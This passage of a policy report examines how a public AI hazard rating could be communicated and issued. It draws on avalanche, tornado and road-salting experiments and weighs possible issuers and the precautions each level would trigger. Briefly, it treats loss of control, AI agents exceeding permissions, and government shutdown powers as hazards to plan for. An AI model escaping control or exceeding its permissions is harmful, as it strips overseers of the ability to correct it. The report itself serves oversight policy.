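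This mistake made no obvious difference to people's plans. Respondents who drew equal steps used the levels much as those who drew growing ones did. About 91 per cent said that an "extreme" rating by itself keeps them out of the backcountry, and 62 per cent said they stay home at both "high" and "extreme". Morgan and colleagues think that people may respond more to the travel advice given with each level than to the size of the steps. If so, the issuer of an AI rating should work harder on the advice than on explaining the scale.

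The people who relied most on the rating tended to have the least training and experience, and they also knew it least well. About 69 per cent of all respondents could list the five levels in order, compared with only 32 per cent of those with no training and ten or fewer days out each winter. Most readers of an AI rating would be closer to the untrained, less experienced group.

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and many came to the survey through avalanche websites. Records of real trips are less reassuring. Morgan and colleagues cite a study of permits and parking in Glacier National Park, British Columbia, in which visitors treated "moderate" and "considerable" much alike when deciding whether to go, even though the danger at least doubles between those two levels.

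*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues) surveyed about 320 users of the Scottish avalanche forecast and 19 of Scotland's 24 professional forecasters. For each danger level, both groups estimated the chance that a person crossing a large, steep slope would trigger an avalanche.

| Danger level | Users' median estimate | Forecasters' median estimate |
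|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2% |
| Moderate | 22% | 17% |
| Considerable | 50% | 50% |
| High | 70% | 74% |
| Very high | 90% | 90% |

Earlier research cited by Ebert and colleagues puts a reasonable upper estimate for "considerable" at about 1 per cent, so the typical answer was at least 50 times too high. The online slider accepted only whole numbers, so people couldn't enter fractions of a per cent, but that can't explain an answer of 50. Both groups also underestimated how fast the danger grows near the top of the scale. The users' median more than quadrupled from "low" to "moderate" but rose by less than a third from "high" to "very high".

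The forecasters' answers show that people can issue useful ratings without a good idea of the probabilities behind them. An organization that issues AI ratings should therefore be wary of asking its assessors to convert rating levels into percentages from memory.

### Words, colours and percentages

Probability words are no more precise than levels. In the same Scottish survey, users took "possible" to mean 35 per cent on average, "likely" 59 per cent and "very likely" 79 per cent, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale. The averages were lower, at 28, 50 and 72, among users who instead estimated the number of avalanches on 100 slopes. Morgan and colleagues cite a finding by Budescu and other researchers that the public understood such words in climate science better when numbers accompanied them.

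*Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, by Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, compared levels and probabilities more directly in a tornado experiment. In it, 489 students at the University of Washington played a game with 40 storms. They received seven forecasts as each storm approached their imaginary home. After a forecast, they could wait for the next one, spend 300 points or slightly more on shelter, or decide against shelter and lose 1,500 points if a tornado hit. They could win money by finishing with enough points.

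One group of students saw the "watch" and "warning" messages that American forecasters use. Others saw a green, yellow or orange bar, a percentage, a range of percentages, or a colour with a range. The experimenters switched to orange or "warning" exactly when shelter became the best choice, so a student who took shelter only then would have made the best choice every time. The students who saw percentages made better decisions even without this hint.

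| What students saw | Average overestimate when the true chance was 25–40% | Storms in which they took shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Watch or warning | 34 percentage points | 37% |
| Colour | 42 percentage points | 36% |
| Percentage | 18 percentage points | 26% |

Colours also led students to confuse likelihood with severity. Students who saw colours tended to expect more damage when they thought a tornado was more likely, even though the instructions said that every storm would be equally strong. People can also misunderstand the order of the colours. In an earlier study that Gulacsik and colleagues cite, 58 per cent of participants ranked the colours of the American terrorism scale in an order that conflicted with the official one.

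Students trusted the percentage forecasts most, at 50 out of 100, and the colours least, at 43. The difference was small, and adding a percentage range to the colour raised trust to 50. Ranges without colours led to decisions about as good as those based on single percentages. These results are encouraging for an AI rating, because its issuer could not honestly give an exact probability but might be able to publish a broad range beside each level.

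The students were 19 on average, and most came from a state where tornadoes are rare. However, *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that numerical forecasts also help people without higher education. Colours and warnings made the students more cautious, which could be worthwhile when the possible loss is a life instead of 1,500 points. But they were more cautious because they overestimated the danger, and people who repeatedly take shelter unnecessarily may stop trusting the forecast.

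This result is hard to apply to AI mainly because the percentages in the game were correct. The computer moved each storm according to the same probabilities it used for the forecasts. For AI, forecasters' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold. The experiment shows that people can use a good probability, but not that a bad one would help them more than a well-made rating.

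### When a small probability sounds too small

Even a correct percentage can make people too relaxed about a serious danger. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes experiments in which students ran a road maintenance company. In one, salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a frost cost $6,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above about 17 per cent (1,000 ÷ 6,000).

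Students who saw the chance of frost made better decisions overall than those who saw only a temperature forecast. But when the chance was between about 17 and 23 per cent, they salted less often than the others. A 20 per cent chance sounds low, but the expected loss from not salting is 0.2 × $6,000 = $1,200, more than the salt costs.

A 2 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic AI attack could sound negligible for the same reason. LeClerc suggests that comparing a rare danger with its usual level might get more attention. By one estimate in the dissertation, smokers have a 1.25 per cent risk of lung cancer and non-smokers 0.22 per cent. The smokers' risk hardly sounds alarming on its own, but it is almost six times that of non-smokers. A rise from "moderate" to "high" also conveys a relative change. But people can overreact to a large relative increase in a tiny risk.

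### Admitting uncertainty

In a survey experiment, avalanche forecast users mostly welcomed information about how unsure the assessors were, even though publishing it could make a rating look weak. Latosuo, Haegeli and colleagues (2024) presented *Users' Awareness and Response to Uncertainty Information in Public Avalanche Forecasts* at a snow science conference, and bergundsteigen's *Caution* (2025) describes the results for mountaineers. Each of the 1,313 participants read an ordinary avalanche forecast and three versions with added statements about uncertainty. Some statements concerned the timing or location of the danger, or the quality of the observations, and others rated the overall uncertainty from 1 to 5.

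Participants who thought a forecast was more uncertain were less willing to enter the backcountry. The added statements didn't make the text harder to understand. Seventy per cent of participants said such information would increase their trust in the avalanche service, while 5 per cent said it would reduce it. But participants found a forecast less useful when they thought it was more uncertain. They may have known they should be careful without knowing what to change, so the researchers recommend adding guidance on how to deal with the uncertainty.

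The overall rating of uncertainty helped because people added up separate warnings poorly. Without it, their estimates of uncertainty stopped rising once a forecast mentioned more than two sources of high uncertainty. An AI notice that lists five gaps in the evidence should therefore also state how uncertain the level is overall.

Readers might be more divided about AI than about snow. The title of a study by Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, indicates that stating uncertainty affects trust differently depending on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. Someone who already thinks AI danger is hype might take "level 4, with level 3 also plausible" as an admission that the assessors are guessing.

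### How the previous level affects the present one

Readers judge each day's danger level partly by the level before it. *Do trends in forecasted avalanche danger affect our perception* reports an experiment with 63 people who work in places exposed to avalanches. On average, they considered level 3 more dangerous when the forecast had fallen from level 4 than when it had risen from level 2. *Trend effects on perceived avalanche hazard* (Terum, Mannberg and Hovem, 2022) found that people seemed to average past and present danger when judging the current risk, but expected the trend to continue.

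If an AI rating rose from 2 to 3, readers might therefore underestimate the present danger while expecting level 4 next. Showing the exact level on the full scale reduced these effects in Terum and colleagues' study, but most remained. Publishing probabilities wouldn't avoid the problem either. *Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015) found in five studies of climate, landslide and earthquake risks that people expected a revised probability to move further in the same direction.

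### Would people ignore a rating after years without a disaster?

Some Australian fire professionals feared that maps of fires that never came would damage trust in later warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn used the road-salting game to test a similar concern, that more false alarms would make people less willing to take precautions (Insurance Journal, *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015).

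According to LeClerc's dissertation, the 354 students in the analysis each made decisions for 60 nights, 18 of which had frost. Salting still cost $1,000, but the penalty for an untreated frost was now $5,000, so the best rule was to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. A computer advised most of the students, using a different threshold for each group. The number of missed frosts can be calculated from the other figures.

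| Advice to salt when the chance of frost was at least | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Frosts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Students who got the most false alarms made the worst decisions and trusted the forecasts least. But raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly improve decisions, trust or willingness to follow the advice. Telling students the probability worked better. At the 20 per cent threshold, it reduced the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, nearly halfway to the best possible figure of $920. Students also followed the advice more often. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, although the evidence for that increase was weaker.

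Evidence from real storms is mixed on the effects of false alarms. Gulacsik and colleagues cite research linking higher false-alarm rates for tornadoes to more casualties later. But people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate don't necessarily match the real rate, and people may not count a close call as a false alarm. LeClerc cites a study of hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. People seem to tolerate some false alarms, especially if they understand why nothing happened.

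Readers may treat a high AI rating followed by a quiet year as a false alarm, even though the issuer never said that a disaster would happen that year. LeClerc notes that people tend to judge a rare event less likely when they learn about it from experience than when they read its probability. Each quiet year would give the public more of that experience.

If "high" means a 5 per cent chance of a severe incident each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If the issuer published the 5 per cent figure at the start, readers could see that five quiet years were the most likely outcome and not a sign of error. Without the figure, they would have to trust the issuer's assurance of this. The issuer could also report near misses in those years as evidence that the danger remained.

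Lowering the level just because people had lost interest would be a mistake. In the game, the highest threshold produced the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 frosts. A company can recover from one icy night, but a single missed AI catastrophe might do more harm than decades of unnecessary precautions. The game also gave students a result after every decision, so it can't show how long people would trust a rating they could rarely check.

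### What could people do at a higher level?

Clear instructions aren't always enough to get people to act. In LeClerc's earlier road experiments, students given a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt the roads did little better than students given the forecast alone. Those given the advice typically stopped following it after about three nights, probably because so many of its warnings were false alarms. Students given both advice and a probability made the best decisions. But *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference summary of similar work, reports that the combination was no better than the probability alone.

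This seems to conflict with Morgan and colleagues' suggestion that travel advice guides skiers. Perhaps skiers can see a reason for the advice in the rest of the bulletin and adapt the advice to their plans, while the students got only an instruction. An AI notice should therefore explain what has changed as well as what to do.

Witte and Allen's *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000) found that frightening messages in health campaigns changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could respond effectively. Very frightening messages that failed to do this produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject. Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015) also found that frightening messages worked better with advice on how to respond, but it identified no conditions in which they backfired. An alarming AI hazard level without advice might therefore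 do little good, but the evidence that it would make people give up is weaker than critics of the Doomsday Clock suggest. Both reviews mostly concern dangers that people can reduce themselves, such as smoking, so they may understate the problem for AI.

People and the organisations they rely on can limit some of the damage from an AI-enabled attack, although they can't avoid one by staying home, as skiers can with avalanches. If the hazard rating for cyberattacks rose, a person could stop AI agents from making payments without approval, back up important files and agree with relatives on a way to verify urgent calls. A hospital could test its backups, practise working with paper records and restrict which systems its own agents can change. A bank could require a second check on unusual transfers and make sure customers could still get cash if its main systems failed.

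Other hazards need different responses. If the biological hazard level rose, a hospital could check its stocks of protective equipment and remind doctors how to report unusual clusters of illness. If the loss-of-control level rose, individuals could do very little beyond limiting their own AI agents and pressing politicians or companies to act. The notice should say so instead of offering advice that has no real effect.

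Whether people can act on a rating also depends on how long they can sustain the response. A hospital can keep tested backups for years, but it can't keep extra staff on duty every night. *Towards the "Perfect" Weather Warning* (Golding, 2022) similarly distinguishes long-range, low-confidence warnings, which can prompt training and other "no regrets" preparations, from short-range, high-confidence warnings, which can justify closing a factory. A standing AI rating suits the first kind of action. A hospital would need a more specific warning for the second, such as news that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in its software.

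### An experiment with AI messages

None of these experiments compared a rating of AI conditions with a prediction of an AI incident. They dealt with snow, ice and tornadoes, and the avalanche studies relied mainly on what people said they would do. Hetland, Myksvoll and colleagues, who reviewed 35 recent studies of decisions in avalanche terrain, also see a need for research designs that can establish causes.

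A direct test for AI could begin with a game in which participants run a simulated hospital for 40 months and decide each month how much to spend on protection against cyberattacks. One group would see a hazard rating from 1 to 5 with a description of current AI capabilities, deployment and safeguards. Another would see a prediction, such as a 4 per cent chance that an AI-enabled attack will close the emergency department within a year. A third group would see both, and a fourth would get only general information about AI. Everyone would receive the same advice on how to protect the hospital, so the advice couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

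The computer would record the true danger, so researchers could score each decision. In some games, they should also put realistic errors in the messages, making the probability ten times too high or too low and the level one step off. If people did better with percentages only when the percentages were accurate, that would be a strong reason to prefer ratings for AI until forecasts improve.

Researchers should also test understanding with factual questions, such as whether "high" means that an attack is more likely than not. In the survey about the Systemic Risk Index, people reported only whether they thought they had understood the index.

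A second trial could measure real behaviour by sending the same kinds of messages to people who use AI agents and recording, with their consent, whether they restrict the agents' permissions. Suppose 10 per cent do so after reading a prediction and 14 per cent after seeing a rating. Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. They should keep sending updates for at least a year, including long periods when the reported level is high but no incident occurs, because the messages may become less effective over time.

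## Who would issue an AI hazard rating, and what would each level trigger?

No government publishes an AI hazard rating. The nearest official proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, released on 17 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Kelly wants official hazard levels for AI models so that the government can regulate their developers. A public rating would instead describe present conditions, and its issuer would need access to unreleased models that didn't depend on the developers' goodwill. A national institute with a legal right to inspect those models comes closest to meeting this need, provided that ministers don't control the level. Each level could then automatically trigger inexpensive precautions, but probably not shutdowns.

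### Senator Kelly's hazard scale

Under Kelly's plan, American agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The work would fall to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. They would set required safeguards for each level and test the levels against real incidents. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would work inside the leading companies and check that the safeguards match each model's risk.

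Kelly takes the idea from two older systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far harm from an accident could reach. In category 1 the harm could be significant beyond the site, in category 2 across the site, and in category 3 only near the accident. Assessors look mainly at how much radioactive material is present and assume nothing contains it, so a strong containment building doesn't lower the category.

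Biosafety levels 1 to 4 describe the precautions in a laboratory. Level 1 is enough for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 suits the tuberculosis bacterium, which people can catch by breathing it in, so the laboratory controls its airflow and restricts entry. At level 4, researchers who study viruses such as Ebola wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets. The same microbe can require different levels for different work. A hospital can test blood samples for HIV at level 2, but staff who produce the virus in large quantities need level 3.

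For AI, the nuclear approach would classify a model by what it could do with its safeguards off, while the biosafety approach would list the protections for each kind of use. Kelly names both without explaining how they would fit together. Both would classify individual models, so neither would show how many hazardous models there are. Similarly, a biosafety sign shows laboratory staff which precautions to take, but not how many more such laboratories have opened in town this year.

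The scale would still help the issuer of a public rating measure the safeguard gap. Kelly's agencies would define the required protection, and the examiners would find out what protection was in place.

Six months may be too short, because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out in its critique of an earlier federal framework, experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Under that framework, a government centre would have developed the methods later with the companies it was measuring. The same objection applies to Kelly's scale, though not equally to all three hazards. Testers can already grade cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, but tests for loss of control are much less developed. The agencies could publish provisional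 levels and revise them, as European avalanche services did with their matrix.

### What assessors inside the companies can publish

Outsiders have recently gained much better access to two leading developers. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to Anthropic employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

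These terms suit research reports better than a regular rating. A study of a model's behavior is still useful a month late, but a monthly rating is wrong on the day it appears if it leaves out the most dangerous new model. Redactions would be less of a problem if a company could remove confidential reasons for a level but not change or withhold the level itself, and if the issuer could state how many passages the company had removed.

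The agreements also cover only the companies that chose to sign them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups argued that audits must be mandatory because companies control how far voluntary transparency goes. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

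Kelly also compares his examiners to bank examiners, but bank supervision is a poor model for informing the public. American examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 and keep the rating confidential, partly because publishing a bad one could start a run on the bank. Examiners inside AI companies could likewise make the companies safer without informing the public.

The US government already keeps its AI testing arrangements secret. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. But it would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Officials were still refusing to release this information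 in early November (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because test questions lose their value if developers can train on them, and details of a weakness can help attackers. But the government could keep both secret and still publish its criteria. If it issued a "moderate" rating under a secret framework, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had passed hard tests or easy ones. The government also buys AI, which gives it reasons to prefer a reassuring level. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described lawmakers attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy while technology companies offered ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue.

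### Five possible issuers

A national AI institute could have the strongest legal powers, but existing institutes don't yet have them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop dangerous activity among the gaps in British policy.

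An American discussion draft would establish a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in law within the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, the draft would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the power to pay experts above normal civil service rates, and the job of evaluating AI systems and monitoring progress. However, its standards would be voluntary, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, who would owe the job to a politician and so be in a weak position to raise the hazard level a month before an election.

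A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would give the Energy Department better access. According to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable review by the research institute MIRI, developers would have to disclose information such as a model's training data, architecture and weights before deploying it. That could still be too late, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

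A scientific panel would be harder for one government to influence. The advisory panel for Bengio and colleagues' report includes representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. It gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, so people who disagree about regulation can still use its findings. But such a panel has no right to inspect unreleased models and would often rate conditions from months earlier.

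Nonprofits can publish results that companies dislike, as the Future of Life Institute did when it gave three developers failing grades. But the institute also signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding rules. Even if its grades are fair, a company with an F can reply that the grader is campaigning for regulation.

An insurer could make inspections a condition of cover. But its rating would affect its own business, because a high level would help justify higher premiums and a low one would help sell policies. It would also have little reason to share its findings with competitors.

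Developers know the most about their own models but can't inspect their rivals' unreleased ones. They also have a lot of money at stake. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A company that published a "high" rating might see its own share price fall.

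The entries on trust in this table are guesses, since researchers haven't tested which issuer people would believe.

| Issuer | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Legal power | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Good, if the law requires it | At risk from ministers | Potentially strong | Varies with trust in the government |
| Scientific panel | Poor | Good | None | Probably good, but few people know it |
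| Nonprofit | Only where companies agree | Good, unless it needs companies' cooperation | None | Lower among people who oppose its policies |
| Insurer | Through contracts with clients | Financial interest in the level | Only through contracts | Probably low |
| Developers | Full for their own models only | Poor | Only over their own models | Probably low |

The best arrangement would probably have a national institute use legal powers to gather the evidence, and a small board, whose members serve fixed terms, set the level and publish how each member voted. Britain already sets its terrorism threat level independently of ministers. Nonprofits such as METR and scientists from other countries could see the confidential evidence and say publicly whether they agreed with the level. The board should also announce changes at a fixed hour and bar anyone who knows of them early from trading AI shares.

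Politicians could still cut the board's budget or appoint friendly members. But if the board had to publish on a fixed date, at least a missing update would be obvious.

### One national scale or many?

In the United States, giving a national institute these powers would mean settling a dispute about federal AI rules. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST write measurable safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Under her plan, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Systems with dangerous capabilities would get closer review, and open-source models would have their own standards.

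Two days later, Londoño (2026) responded for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He thought a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws with one set of rules, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The groups behind the September letter instead want a federal minimum that lets states go further. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress cancels state laws before federal agencies have working tests, there could be a period in which neither system protects anyone.

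Londoño's argument is stronger for levels than for triggers. Snow conditions differ from one valley to the next, but people in California and Texas can use the same AI model, so two official ratings of it would mostly cause confusion. States could share one scale and still require different precautions at each level, as Australian states could with a common fire rating. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which is Londoño's concern, but the public would have to learn only one scale.

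### Which actions suit a standing level?

A standing level suits cheap, lasting precautions better than drastic ones, which need a higher chance of attack to be worthwhile. Suppose an AI-enabled attack on a country's hospitals and utilities would cost $50 billion. Testing all their backups costs $20 million a year and would reduce the loss by a tenth, or $5 billion, so the tests are worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.4 per cent a year ($20 million ÷ $5 billion). Suspending the most capable models for two weeks costs $2 billion and would prevent half the expected loss from an attack in that time, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in those two weeks is above 8 per cent ($2 billion ÷ $25 billion).

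A rating that stays at "high" for two years could easily justify the tests, but officials would need evidence of a more immediate danger to justify the suspension.

The table below shows measures that each level of a cyberattack rating could trigger. Asterisks mark measures that a source has proposed, and the others are illustrative. The level assigned to each measure is also illustrative, because none of these sources links its measure to a public rating.

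| Level | Developers | Infrastructure operators | Governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Low | Get an independent audit before release* | Secure the systems they control* | Test the most advanced models before release* | Install updates and keep backups |
| 2 Moderate | Report near misses within a week | Test that backups work | Warn operators about new methods of attack | Make AI agents ask before spending money |
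| 3 Considerable | Give cyber defenders access to advanced AI* | Install urgent security fixes within days | Help small hospitals and utilities do the same | Agree on a way to verify urgent calls |
| 4 High | Accept closer review of dangerous models* | Stop AI agents from changing critical systems | Decide within a week whether to restrict any model | Remove AI agents' access to bank accounts |
| 5 Extreme | Carry out any order to stop a model | Move essential services to separate backups | Shut down or restrict dangerous models* | Follow instructions for the affected services |

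The audits and closer reviews come from Cantwell. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government tests for frontier models and outside scrutiny that increases with risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. It also says cyber defenders should have advanced AI before attackers' capabilities spread. In an earlier post, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

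The measures at level 1 would always apply. If audits began only at level 3, developers could treat a "low" rating as permission to skip them, and a company could advertise that it had released its model in safe conditions. The issuer also shouldn't publish "low" merely because a developer has refused to cooperate. It could publish "not enough evidence" instead.

The shutdown power at level 5 comes from a House bill that followed the Hugging Face attack and would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post, objects that emergency proposals in California and Congress don't settle what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one or whether anyone had tested the procedure. A published level could supply part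 of the evidence. But if level 5 automatically shut down products worth billions of dollars, the board would face enormous pressure to stay at level 4. Scientists at American volcano observatories already consider the social and economic consequences when they change an alert level. It would be better for level 5 to require elected officials to decide promptly and publish their reasons, so that the board would be responsible only for describing the danger.

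A government also can't shut down every copy of an open-weight model, so for those models the operators' precautions matter much more than its power to stop a developer.

Attackers could read the notices too. For models already on sale, a general statement that safeguards are weak would tell them little, because they can test the models themselves. They can't test an unreleased model, so the issuer should be more careful about what it reveals in that case. It could publish the level and the advice immediately, send the technical details only to developers and infrastructure operators who need them, and release those details to everyone once the weakness can no longer be exploited.
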